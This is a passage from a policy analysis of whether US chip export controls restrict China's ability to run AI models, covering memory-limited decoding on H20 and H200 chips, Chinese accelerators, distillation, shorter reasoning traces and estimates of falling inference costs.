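The restriction to low batch sizes matters a great deal. If Epoch's rack had only 15 per cent of its arithmetic speed and the same memory, the arithmetic time would rise from 1.5n to 10n, and arithmetic would become the limit at about 91 queries instead of 869. Below 91 queries, the two racks would write tokens equally fast. Above that, the weakened rack would stay at 100,000 tokens a second, while the original would rise to 667,000. This is only a rough guide to the H20, which is an older generation of chip than those in the rack, but it shows that fast memory makes up for slow arithmetic only while batches are small. An operator with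 many users and few chips wants large batches, so a shortage of chips pushes it towards the batch sizes at which the H20 is weak.

An operator can avoid some of this by using different chips for the two stages. Cerebras, an American maker of very large AI chips, is doing this with Nvidia. In its first version, Nvidia's GB300 racks process the prompts and Cerebras's machines write the answers. A Chinese company could process prompts on chips with more arithmetic capacity, such as its H800s, and write answers on H20s. In the example, the weakened rack would then reach its arithmetic limit at about 300 queries instead of 91. When agents reuse stored context, the effect is similar because this removes most of the prefill work.

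Other software improvements favour chips that can do more arithmetic. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, keeping those that match its own choices. The chips read the weights and the KV cache once for several tokens instead of once for each. Epoch estimates that this triples decode output at a fixed batch size and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times, but it helps only while memory is the limit. If it cut the memory time in the example to a third, the original rack would reach its arithmetic limit at about 220 queries and the weakened one at about 30.

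Somala described a similar effect from multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek technique that compresses the KV cache by more than 90 per cent. He accepted that it makes short and medium-length tasks depend more on arithmetic speed, which widens the gap between new and old chips, but he also expected it to let China's existing chips run more queries.

### How older chips perform on agent work

The SemiAnalysis tests give some support to Somala's view of older chips. The H200 was competitive with Nvidia's newer B200 in performance per dollar when running DeepSeek V4 for a small number of simultaneous users. Customers also still value the older generation. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed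 to pay up to twice the original rate. A general shortage of chips probably explains much of this increase, since rents for a newer Blackwell model had also risen by more than 60 per cent.

The H200 fell behind with many simultaneous users because it ran out of fast memory. The operator can move part of the KV cache to a server's ordinary memory, but Quilici and colleagues found that on the H200 this caused unreasonable delays as the number of users grew. On Qwen3.5, another large Chinese model, the newer B300 gave 12 times the H100's performance per dollar. Part of that gap comes from software. When Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, ran badly on Hopper chips, the testers partly blamed Nvidia and the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, for not tuning the software for those chips. A Chinese company that depends on Hopper chips has good reason to do that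 tuning itself.

Adding memory to a server increases the amount of context it can hold more than proportionally, because the model's weights take up a fixed amount and only the rest can hold users' contexts. At half a byte per weight, V4's 1.6 trillion weights take up about 800 gigabytes, which is more than half of the memory in an eight-chip B200 server and about a third of that in an eight-chip B300 server. The B300 has 50 per cent more memory than the B200, but in the V4 tests the B300 server kept about 43 million tokens of context in fast memory, compared with about 22 million for the B200 server.

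Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory in total, which is not enough to hold even V4's weights at that precision. An operator would have to spread the model over several servers, and Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 15 H20s. This weakens Somala's point about scattered data centres but doesn't refute it. A site needs dozens of well-linked chips to run these models, far fewer than the thousands needed for training, but many of the small, unconnected collections that An Lin described may not have even that many.

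### High-bandwidth memory and China's own chips

In the December 2024 conversation on ChinaTalk, Heim said that the new ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China probably affected deployment more than training, because running models generally uses more memory. He did not think the government's documents gave this as a motive. The ban is the strongest argument against the claim that controls hardly restrict inference, because it covers the part of the chip that limits decode. But China still gets this memory with every H20 or H200 that Washington allows in.

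*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes the supply of high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck for AI hardware production worldwide. Somala's May 2026 analysis, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. A Chinese chipmaker that cannot import the memory has to use its stockpile or find a domestic supplier.

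In early 2025 Somala reported that DeepSeek had got 60 per cent of an H100's inference performance from the Ascend 910C, a chip from Huawei, China's best-known designer of AI chips. Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs that year, along with 300,000 of the older 910B. At 60 per cent each, the 910Cs would do the inference work of about 60,000 H100s, a small number compared with the million or more H20s that Nvidia made in 2024. Only about 40 per cent of the 910Cs coming off the production line worked, though that was twice the previous year's share.

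In September 2025 Huawei announced successors designed separately for the two stages of inference. It planned to release the Ascend 950PR, for prefill, in early 2026 and the 950DT, for decode, at the end of that year, both with high-bandwidth memory of its own design. The 950DT's memory was to deliver 4 terabytes a second, the same as the H20's and half as much as a Blackwell chip's. If Huawei can get enough of this memory and enough working processors to make these chips in large numbers, China will have a domestic substitute for the H20 with several times its arithmetic throughput.

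A smaller Chinese company, the Shanghai chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX, has published more recent results. It demonstrated its Tiangai 300 to journalists and reported 1.05 times the H200's throughput per card, with prefill and decode on separate chips, according to City News Service's *Iluvatar CoreX's New GPU Matches Nvidia H200 in Inference Tests*. DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026) notes that the company released the benchmarks itself and that they cover selected workloads. The results are evidence that a Chinese design can match the strongest chip the United States approves for China, at least on tasks its maker chose, but they don't show how many of the chips Iluvatar can produce.

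### Whether newer chips are pulling away

A measurement Epoch published in November 2026 bears directly on Somala's estimate for older chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Jason Li, found that the combined capacity for agent work of AI chips sold worldwide grew 4.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 (90 per cent range 4.2 to 5.1), while their combined 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. Li measured capacity for agent work with Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which he built to take account of memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process (iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла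 за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026).

This is the long-context, memory-limited work on which Somala expected old chips to perform closest to new ones. Yet the index rates one GB300, a late Blackwell chip, at eight times an H200. The H200 therefore has about 12 per cent of the newer chip's performance, far below his figure of 60 to 70 per cent. The GB300 has about twice the H200's memory capacity and 1.7 times its memory speed, so neither explains the gap alone. It also works in a rack of 72 closely linked chips and does arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, and the index's rating reflects both.

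The 4.6-fold figure measures the whole world's stock of chips, so it reflects how many chips companies bought as well as how good the chips were. The division of capacity between types of chip is better evidence that the advantage of newer chips is growing. Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak arithmetic in mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of its capacity for agents, so the other half of the arithmetic supplied only 27 per cent. A country with a tenth of the world's arithmetic and no Blackwell chips would have only about 5 per cent of the world's agent capacity if its chips were typical of the rest. It might have less, because the rest includes Google's newest chips, which alone supplied 14 per cent of the world total. China's position is better than this to the extent that its companies rent Blackwell chips abroad, which the November 2026 rule on remote access now restricts.

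The index describes hardware performance under ideal conditions. When Epoch checked it against Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of its predicted output. The eightfold gap would remain if the H200 fell short by the same proportion, but would shrink to about fourfold if the H200 met its prediction.

The same report suggests that the gap opened mostly in one step, from Hopper to Blackwell. Epoch expects the next step, from the GB300 to the VR200 in Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, to raise agent capacity per chip by a factor of about 2.2. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a similar gain on a standard industry test, with a 72-chip Vera Rubin system 95 per cent faster than the GB300. Nvidia claims far more in Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026), which puts Vera Rubin's output on agent work at up to 30 times the GB300's for the same electricity. That figure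 is Nvidia's best case, and it measures output per megawatt rather than per chip.

If Epoch's estimates for both steps are right, an H200 can do about one-eighteenth as much agent work as a VR200. The United States allows the H200 into China and bars the VR200, so for agents the controls restrict running models much more than Somala's comparison of memory speeds implied. His argument is stronger for short batches and modest numbers of users, where an H20 or H200 is still a good chip. A Chinese laboratory or ministry that needs to run a model for a few hundred people can still do so on hardware it already owns.

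## The case that distillation and shorter reasoning cut the compute needed

Whether a country has enough chips also depends on how much work each answer takes. Developers can reduce that work by training a model to reason more briefly, which shortens the answer, and by distilling a strong model into a smaller one, which reduces the weights that the chips read for each token. The savings multiply, so a model that uses a third of the weights per token and a third of the tokens per answer needs a ninth of the memory time.

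People who take this view accept that reasoning models use a lot of compute, but they expect the amount needed for any given task to fall to a small fraction within a year or two after a model can first do it. A country short of chips would then still get each new ability, but later.

### Distillation from a developer's own model

A developer distils a reasoning model by having it solve many problems, keeping the good attempts and training a second model to predict the text of those attempts token by token. The examples show the second model how to check its work and abandon a bad approach, so it does not have to discover this by trial and error.

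DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. The table shows DeepSeek's own results for four of them on the 2024 AIME and on GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of GPQA questions.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion (about 37 billion used per token) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
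| Distilled, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model saves less chip time than its size suggests. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so the chips read nearly as much memory per token for the distilled model as for R1. If memory speed is the limit and the reasoning traces are equally long, the same chips generate about 2.6 times as many tokens with the 14-billion model as with R1, and solve about 2.3 times as many competition problems after allowing for its lower score.

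At one byte per weight, the 32-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes, a third of the memory of a single H20, while R1 takes up 671 gigabytes and has to be spread across a group of linked chips. Distillation therefore makes the small, unconnected collections of chips in China more useful, since they cannot hold the largest models.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples. It scored 47 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled model of the same size. A small model gained far more from copying a strong reasoner than from reinforcement learning, so distillation depends on somebody first building the strong reasoner.

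In May 2025 DeepSeek used traces from an updated R1 to train an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's newer Qwen3 family, and reported a score of 86 per cent on AIME 2024. That was 10 points higher than the same model scored before distillation and about equal to Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter model. But on GPQA Diamond the distilled model scored about 61 per cent, no better than before. The AIME 2024 questions had also been public for more than a year, so some of the gain on that test may come from training text that resembled them.

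Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists distillation among the main reasons that models get cheaper to run, but suggests that distillation has limits. Below some size, a model probably can't carry out long and varied tasks, regardless of training. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so their scores probably overstate how much capability distillation preserves.

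### Distillation from a rival's model

A developer can also distil a model it does not own by paying for access, sending it many problems and training on the replies. This is attractive to a company short of chips, because the rival's chips do the most compute-intensive part. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. Its terms of service forbid using those outputs to develop competing products.

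Collecting the examples takes little compute. A set of 800,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each would total 8 billion tokens. The hypothetical Country B, which can produce a trillion tokens a day, could generate them in about 12 minutes. Chip restrictions therefore do little to stop distillation once a company has access to a strong model.

A strong model's owner can make copying harder by hiding its reasoning traces. OpenAI showed only summaries of o1's traces, so rivals could not collect them in full. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, told ChinaTalk in January 2025 that exposing a model's chain of thought might let others distil the ability and use it more cheaply elsewhere. He was unsure how well this would work in the long run, and expected companies to adapt.

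A company that distills a rival's model also stays behind that rival. It can start only after the stronger model is on sale, and its results depend on what the owner lets customers see. If controls keep Chinese companies from building the strongest models, those companies can still have distilled versions, but later and on terms set by American companies. R1 is a partial exception because DeepSeek built that teacher model itself.

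### Training models to write shorter traces

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to be brief. One remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts a little from the reward for every token:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) − λ × N

where N is the length of the trace in thousands of tokens and λ sets the size of the penalty. Take λ = 0.01 and an easy problem that the model solves 80 per cent of the time with 2,000 tokens and 85 per cent of the time with 10,000. The short trace earns 0.78 on average and the long one 0.75, so training favours the short one. On a hard problem, where the same lengths give 5 and 40 per cent, the short trace earns 0.03 and the long one 0.30, and the model keeps reasoning at length.

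If the developer raises λ to 0.05, both traces on the hard problem earn a negative reward, but the short one loses less, so the model would learn to give up early on hard problems. A length penalty saves tokens with little loss of accuracy only if the developer sets it low enough to preserve the long traces that hard problems need.

A fixed thinking budget caps the length of a model's reasoning at inference time. When a trace reaches the maximum length the operator has chosen, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. The operator knows in advance how many tokens its users can consume, which helps when chips are scarce, but the model fails on problems it would have solved with more time.

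The third method varies the length of reasoning by task. Some models estimate how hard questions are and reason longer on harder ones, and many let the customer choose an effort level. This saves the most compute when hard questions are rare.

Epoch's reply gives an example of how much shorter reasoning can get. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million to solve about the same share. The cost fell only about threefold, however, which implies that the price per token was nearly three times as high. If GPT-5.2 costs more per token because it is a larger model, the saving in chip time is also closer to threefold than to the ninefold fall in tokens.

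That comparison is between two different models, so it combines the effects of better training and a lower effort level. Epoch also reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less verbose between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Later savings can be small. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured 15,000 output tokens per task for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort and 16,000 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

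### How fast the price of a fixed result falls

The price of reaching a given benchmark score, tracked over time, reflects all these savings together. The most careful estimate is *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT FutureTech research group. It uses archived web pages to recover prices from April 2024 to November 2025, then multiplies them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. This cost includes the long traces of reasoning models, which a comparison of prices per token leaves out.

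They then fitted an equation to the results:

log(cost of the test) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where gains are harder. The coefficient b₂ measures how fast the cost changes at a fixed score. The main estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since customers looking for value would choose among these.

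The cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond and on a mock version of AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, was similar but much less certain because it was based on only 21 prices. Including models that were not the best value reduced the yearly fall by almost a factor of two.

Some of the fall in price doesn't reflect a saving in compute, because prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits or rent better hardware. To separate out these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition should keep their prices near cost. They divided the price trend for these models by the improvement in hardware, which left a fall of about threefold a year. They attribute this to better algorithms, including distillation and better training data.

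Only that threefold part is sure to help a country under compute denial, because the controls withhold better hardware and a lower profit margin does not free any chips. The threefold figure is also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses the MIT results, puts the algorithmic part on GPQA Diamond at 3.22 times a year, with a 90 per cent range of 1.54 to 6.75, and the hardware part at about 1.3.

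### Epoch's reply to Ord

In an essay on reinforcement learning, Ord argued that this kind of training helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. On this view, each gain adds to the cost of every use, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users.

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch accepts much of this, including that harder tasks often need more steps and that users pay for them each time. But it argues that the cost falls over time because smaller models come to match larger ones, software makes each token cheaper, models need fewer tokens and hardware improves. Epoch estimates "very roughly" that these changes together cut costs by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. In its example, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would, at the faster rate, cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate, it would cost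 $2,000 after two years.

Ord and Epoch also disagree about how much training can replace long reasoning. Ord compared two panels of a chart that OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, roughly half the gain. At that rate, matching the full gain from inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning. Epoch replied that the chart had few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that better training algorithms can more than double the gain from the same increase in training compute, at least at small scale. If Epoch is right, developers can get more of a model's ability from training, which is done once, and less from longer answers.

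Ord is concerned with the newest abilities, while Epoch looks at those that already exist. Gundlach and colleagues measured both trends in the same data and found that the cost of a fixed score fell while the cost of running the best models of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast once the researchers held spending constant, though rising costs explained much less of the progress on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rising cost per task to models completing longer tasks, and estimates that the models still cost about 3 per cent of what a person would for the same work.

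### Larger estimates, and one that finds no clear fall per task

In September 2026 Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which estimates that cost has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. For each score on five benchmarks, they found the cheapest model that reached it at each date and counted the tokens it used. In one of their examples, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions at 81 per cent accuracy for about 30 cents each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall.

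The cost of reaching a given score fell fastest just after the first model reached it, by 66 per cent a quarter on average, and the decline slowed to 32 per cent a quarter after two years. Over a year, those rates amount to a 75-fold fall and a fivefold fall. As Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports, Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the steep early fall comes from lower profits rather than lower compute use. They also warn that developers may train specifically for well-known tests, and that customers do not switch to the cheapest model whenever one appears.

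In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute studied prices across the whole market by combining 21,024 list prices with estimates of each model's ability drawn from 64 benchmarks. For a model of given ability, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent range of 10 to 59 per cent. This is a factor of 1.7 a year, far less than a factor of 13. The fall came in a few months when cheap new models entered the market, among them R1 and o3-mini in February 2025, and the price index did not fall between January and July 2026.

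The August version of the paper also reported a result for the price per completed task, which is more relevant here because it accounts for the length of the answer. Zhu withdrew that result in the November revision. The revised estimates range from a rise of 0.79 a year to a fall of 0.48, in logarithms, and each one's uncertainty range includes zero. The main problem is that he had only one measurement of each model's tokens per task, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some level in Emberson and Roodman's study, so he says the data cannot test that study's 13-fold figure.

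The estimates measure different things, and both matter to a government short of chips. If it could steer its companies to the cheapest adequate model for each task, the savings would be closer to Emberson and Roodman's estimate. If companies kept using their existing models, savings would come more slowly. None of the studies measures chip time directly, but the MIT estimate of a threefold yearly gain comes closest.

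### What cheaper answers do for a country short of chips

In the two-country example, if better training cut each task from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 with no loss of quality, B could serve all its users again with half its chips. A cut to 2,000 tokens would be just enough to serve them all.

At the MIT estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.22 times a year, B would wait about 17 months for that fivefold saving. At the ends of the range, the wait would be 10 months or nearly four years. Using fewer tokens is not enough if the new model is larger. The FrontierMath comparison would cut B's tokens per task to about 1,200, but if each token took nearly three times as much chip time, as the prices suggest, B could still serve only about 300 million tasks.

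This is a strong answer to the threshold version of the argument for compute denial, as long as people in Country B keep using AI for the same tasks. It is weaker against the quality and feedback versions because Country A gets the same savings and, as Heim and Huang pointed out, can use them to go further.

In the example, at 1,000 tokens per task, both countries need half a trillion tokens a day to serve their users. A has 9.5 trillion left over and B has half a trillion, so A's advantage in spare capacity is 19 to 1, almost twice its advantage in chips. A's companies can use the surplus for harder problems, foreign customers or research on the next model. Greater efficiency can therefore close the gap in what ordinary users get while widening the gap in other uses of compute, unless A runs out of useful work for its spare chips.

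Brundage made a similar argument about distillation in the ChinaTalk interview. He imagined that both countries had the best possible model, already reduced to its smallest size. Each would still want to run many copies at once, to work on cyber security, homework and cancer, and to make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a difficult problem. In his view, export controls would still be "critically important".

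### Whether an efficiency lead can outweigh fewer chips

Somala argued that Chinese companies were ahead in efficiency and that this lead could make up for their shortage of chips. He wrote that R1 performed competitively with o1 at about 27 times lower inference cost. If the controls left China with a fifteenth as much hardware as the United States, but its models were 30 times as efficient, China could run twice as much inference (30/15).

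The division is correct, but the 27-fold figure is almost certainly a ratio of prices. When R1 appeared, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, which is 27 times less in both cases. What a customer pays depends on the seller's profit as well as on its chips:

price ratio = cost ratio × (o1's markup ÷ R1's markup)

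With 27 in place of 30, China comes out ahead by a factor of 27/15, or 1.8. The conclusion reverses if OpenAI's markup on o1 was more than 1.8 times DeepSeek's on R1. That is quite plausible, because OpenAI had almost no competition for reasoning models in late 2024, while DeepSeek was entering the market with a model that anyone could download and sell. However, neither company published its costs at the time.

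The price per token also leaves out how many tokens each model writes. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* confirmed that openly released models tend to use more tokens than closed ones on similar tasks. If R1 needed 1.5 times as many tokens as o1, a hypothetical figure, the ratio would fall from 27 to 18, and a markup 1.2 times DeepSeek's would wipe out China's lead.

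Even if the 27-fold advantage had been real, China would not have kept it for long. Somala attributes R1's efficiency to activating only a small part of the model for each token, compressing the KV cache and storing some weights at lower precision. DeepSeek published its methods along with the weights. An American company with 15 times the chips could run R1 and serve 15 times as many people, or use the same techniques in its own models. American companies publish much less about their methods, so Chinese developers have less to copy.

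American companies have also made large gains. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent in July 2026. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company had used its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rewrite the calculation that produces each token, removing work that left chips idle. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Luna then matched the score of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship in March, at about a thirteenth of the price per token. It also appeared to cost less per task than models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax, if the test tasks resemble real ones. These figures are prices, not direct measures of compute, but Somala used the same kind of evidence, and by mid-2026 it no longer favoured China.

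Chip controls may themselves produce an efficiency lead. The Brookings Institution's *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that engineers who cannot get more chips find better methods, while those with plenty feel less pressure to. Its evidence concerns training, but the same incentive applies to running models. Brundage accepted that the controls had made DeepSeek more efficient, but replied that if having fewer chips were an advantage, the United States should take chips away from its own companies. He also cited DeepSeek's chief executive, who said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

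Somala noted that Chinese laboratories could keep future breakthroughs secret. A secret method that made models 30 times cheaper to run would justify his calculation until an American laboratory found an equivalent. To keep the method secret, a Chinese company would have to stop releasing the models that depend on it, because anyone who downloads a model can study how it works.

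## How much compute per query has grown

A query takes more chip time if the model reads or writes more tokens, or uses more weights for each token. Researchers can count the tokens, but they usually have to guess a closed model's size from its price. Most estimates therefore track tokens or money, which can be converted only roughly into chip time.

### Tokens per answer on the same questions

Reasoning models use considerably more compute per query than ordinary models. *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference with Sparse Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025) compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen family on AIME problems. Qwen-2.5-32B, which does not reason at length, generated an average of 2,593 tokens per problem, while the reasoning model Qwen3-14B generated 13,542. The paper gives the ratio as nearly 7, but its averages give 5.2. But the reasoning model has less than half as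 many weights, so when memory speed is the limit, it needs about 2.3 times as much chip time per problem, before counting its larger KV cache.

Reasoning traces then kept getting longer for a while. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that answers to benchmark questions were growing. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites Epoch for a growth rate of roughly five times a year among reasoning models.

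Not all of the newest models follow that trend. Du and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, MIT and Nvidia, ran 37 combinations of model and effort setting on the same 200 problems in mathematics, programming and science. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens per answer. Its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged 7,481 and solved 83 per cent of the problems, against 84.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. Token use fell 8.6-fold within eight months in the FrontierMath comparison described earlier, but by only about 6 per cent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

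Users can also make answers longer again by raising the effort setting. In tests by Du and colleagues, GPT-5.5 used 4,692 tokens per answer at medium effort and 13,271 at its highest, and its accuracy rose from 86 to 90 per cent. The gaps in token use are probably wider than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose 200 problems on which models' token counts varied most.

Models can now solve some problems without a reasoning trace. *Think Fast* (2026) measures the hardest problems that models can solve when they must answer immediately. The leading models succeed about half the time on problems that take a person a little over three minutes, a limit that has doubled roughly every year for six years. An early reasoning model, o3-mini, needed about 1,500 reasoning tokens for such problems.

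### Chinese models write longer traces

In mid-2025 Nous Research put the same questions to open-weight and closed models. It could not read most closed models' full traces, so it counted the tokens the companies billed for. Open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple questions such as the capital of Australia. Newer closed models used fewer tokens than their predecessors, while newer models from DeepSeek and Alibaba used more.

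Releasing a model's weights does not cause it to use more reasoning tokens. On one AIME problem, an updated R1 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 268, though both have open weights. Nous Research found that gpt-oss-120b wrote in clipped phrases and rechecked its result far less often.

The gap remained in 2026. Du and colleagues found that the main Chinese models averaged between 26,000 and 84,000 tokens per answer, and OpenAI's between 3,000 and 13,000. The gap was widest between DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which averaged 83,585 tokens, and GPT-5.4, which averaged 3,177 with almost the same accuracy. This comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek, because its model ran at maximum effort and OpenAI's at medium. Claude Opus 4.6 also used as many tokens as some of the Chinese models.

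DeepSeek's 200 answers nevertheless cost $4.70 in total, against $9.50 for GPT-5.4's, so DeepSeek's price per token was about a fiftieth of OpenAI's. V4 Flash is probably a much smaller model, but part of the difference is OpenAI's profit.

Small models do not always save chip time, however. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the 9-billion-weight model wrote answers 4.4 times as long as those of the 397-billion-weight model, which uses only 17 billion of its weights for each token. The small model therefore did about 2.3 times as much arithmetic with its weights per answer, yet it solved 21.5 per cent of the problems, while the large model solved 67.5 per cent. A developer that distils a model into a smaller one can lose part of the saving unless it also trains the small model to write short answers.

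### What people send, and what they spend

The requests people send have also changed. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to hundreds of models. The average request grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025, counting both the prompt and the answer. Prompts grew about fourfold, and answers, including reasoning traces, almost threefold. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as others, so a shift towards programming accounts for some of the growth. OpenRouter's users choose their own models and may not resemble people who use a single company's chatbot.

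Spending inside OpenAI has risen much faster. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and members at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) read earlier values off OpenAI's chart, which were close to nothing in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the spending doubled roughly every month in the latest period.

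Much of this increase seems to be additional work. OpenAI reports that before June its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked, and that by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Running time therefore more than tripled while median spending rose about fourfold, though a total and a median are not strictly comparable. Willison guesses that the sharp rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a higher price per token may explain some of that rise.

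A third measure is the cost of running benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost rose 3- to 18-fold a year for the best models, but the figure is rough because it rests on only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five each on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Across all the models in their data, the average cost of a SWE-bench run stayed about level, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test. OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case, costing about $3,000 per task at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

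### More compute for the same task, or larger tasks

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the cost per task can rise for two very different reasons. Models may take on larger tasks, which would also have taken a person longer, or they may use more compute on a task of a given size. Redwood reserves the term "inference scaling" for using more compute relative to what a person would cost:

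AI cost per task = human cost of the task × AI's share of human cost

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $3, or 3 per cent of the human cost. If next year's model does an eight-hour task for $24, the cost per task has risen eightfold but is still 3 per cent of the human cost. Developers can keep raising the cost per task in this way for as long as they can make models that handle longer tasks. If the new model instead uses $24 on the same one-hour task, it costs 24 per cent as much as the person, and after another fourfold increase the two would cost about the same. Redwood also expects intermediate cases, mostly on work that is easy to check, where eight times the compute only doubles the length of task a model can do. The model would then do a two-hour task for $24, or 12 per cent of the human cost.

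The distinction affects how much work a country loses when it is short of chips. If the share stays at 3 per cent, the same chips replace the same number of hours of human work a day, but in fewer and larger tasks, so counting the tasks served would overstate the loss. If compute per one-hour task rises eightfold, the same chips replace an eighth as many hours.

Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from larger tasks at a roughly constant share of human cost. It makes an exception for the methods that achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on using far more compute relative to human cost. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, since the curves in Redwood's charts use invented data.

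*Think Fast* compared how long problems take people with how many reasoning tokens o3-mini needs for them, and found that human time grows roughly as the number of tokens raised to the power 0.85. Problems that take people ten times as long therefore need about 15 times as many tokens, so the model's cost relative to a person's rises by a factor of about 1.5. This suggests that larger tasks account for most of the extra compute, at least for a fixed model. But the problems took people minutes, and the relationship may not hold for work that takes hours or days.

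The table sorts the estimates on this basis.

| Source | What it compares | Dates | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference with Sparse Self-Speculative Decoding* | Tokens per AIME answer, ordinary and reasoning model | Published 2025 | 5.2 times more | Same task |
| Epoch AI, cited by Du and colleagues | Tokens per reasoning-model answer on benchmarks | Reported 2025 | About 5 times more a year | Mostly same task |
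| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the best model on a benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3 to 18 times more a year | Same task |
| Du and colleagues | Tokens per answer, GPT-5.5 at medium and highest effort | 2026 | 2.8 times more | Same task |
| Nous Research | Tokens per answer, open-weight and closed models | Mid-2025 | 1.5 to 4 times more for open-weight models | Same task |
| Epoch AI | Tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath | April to December 2025 | 8.6 times fewer | Same task |
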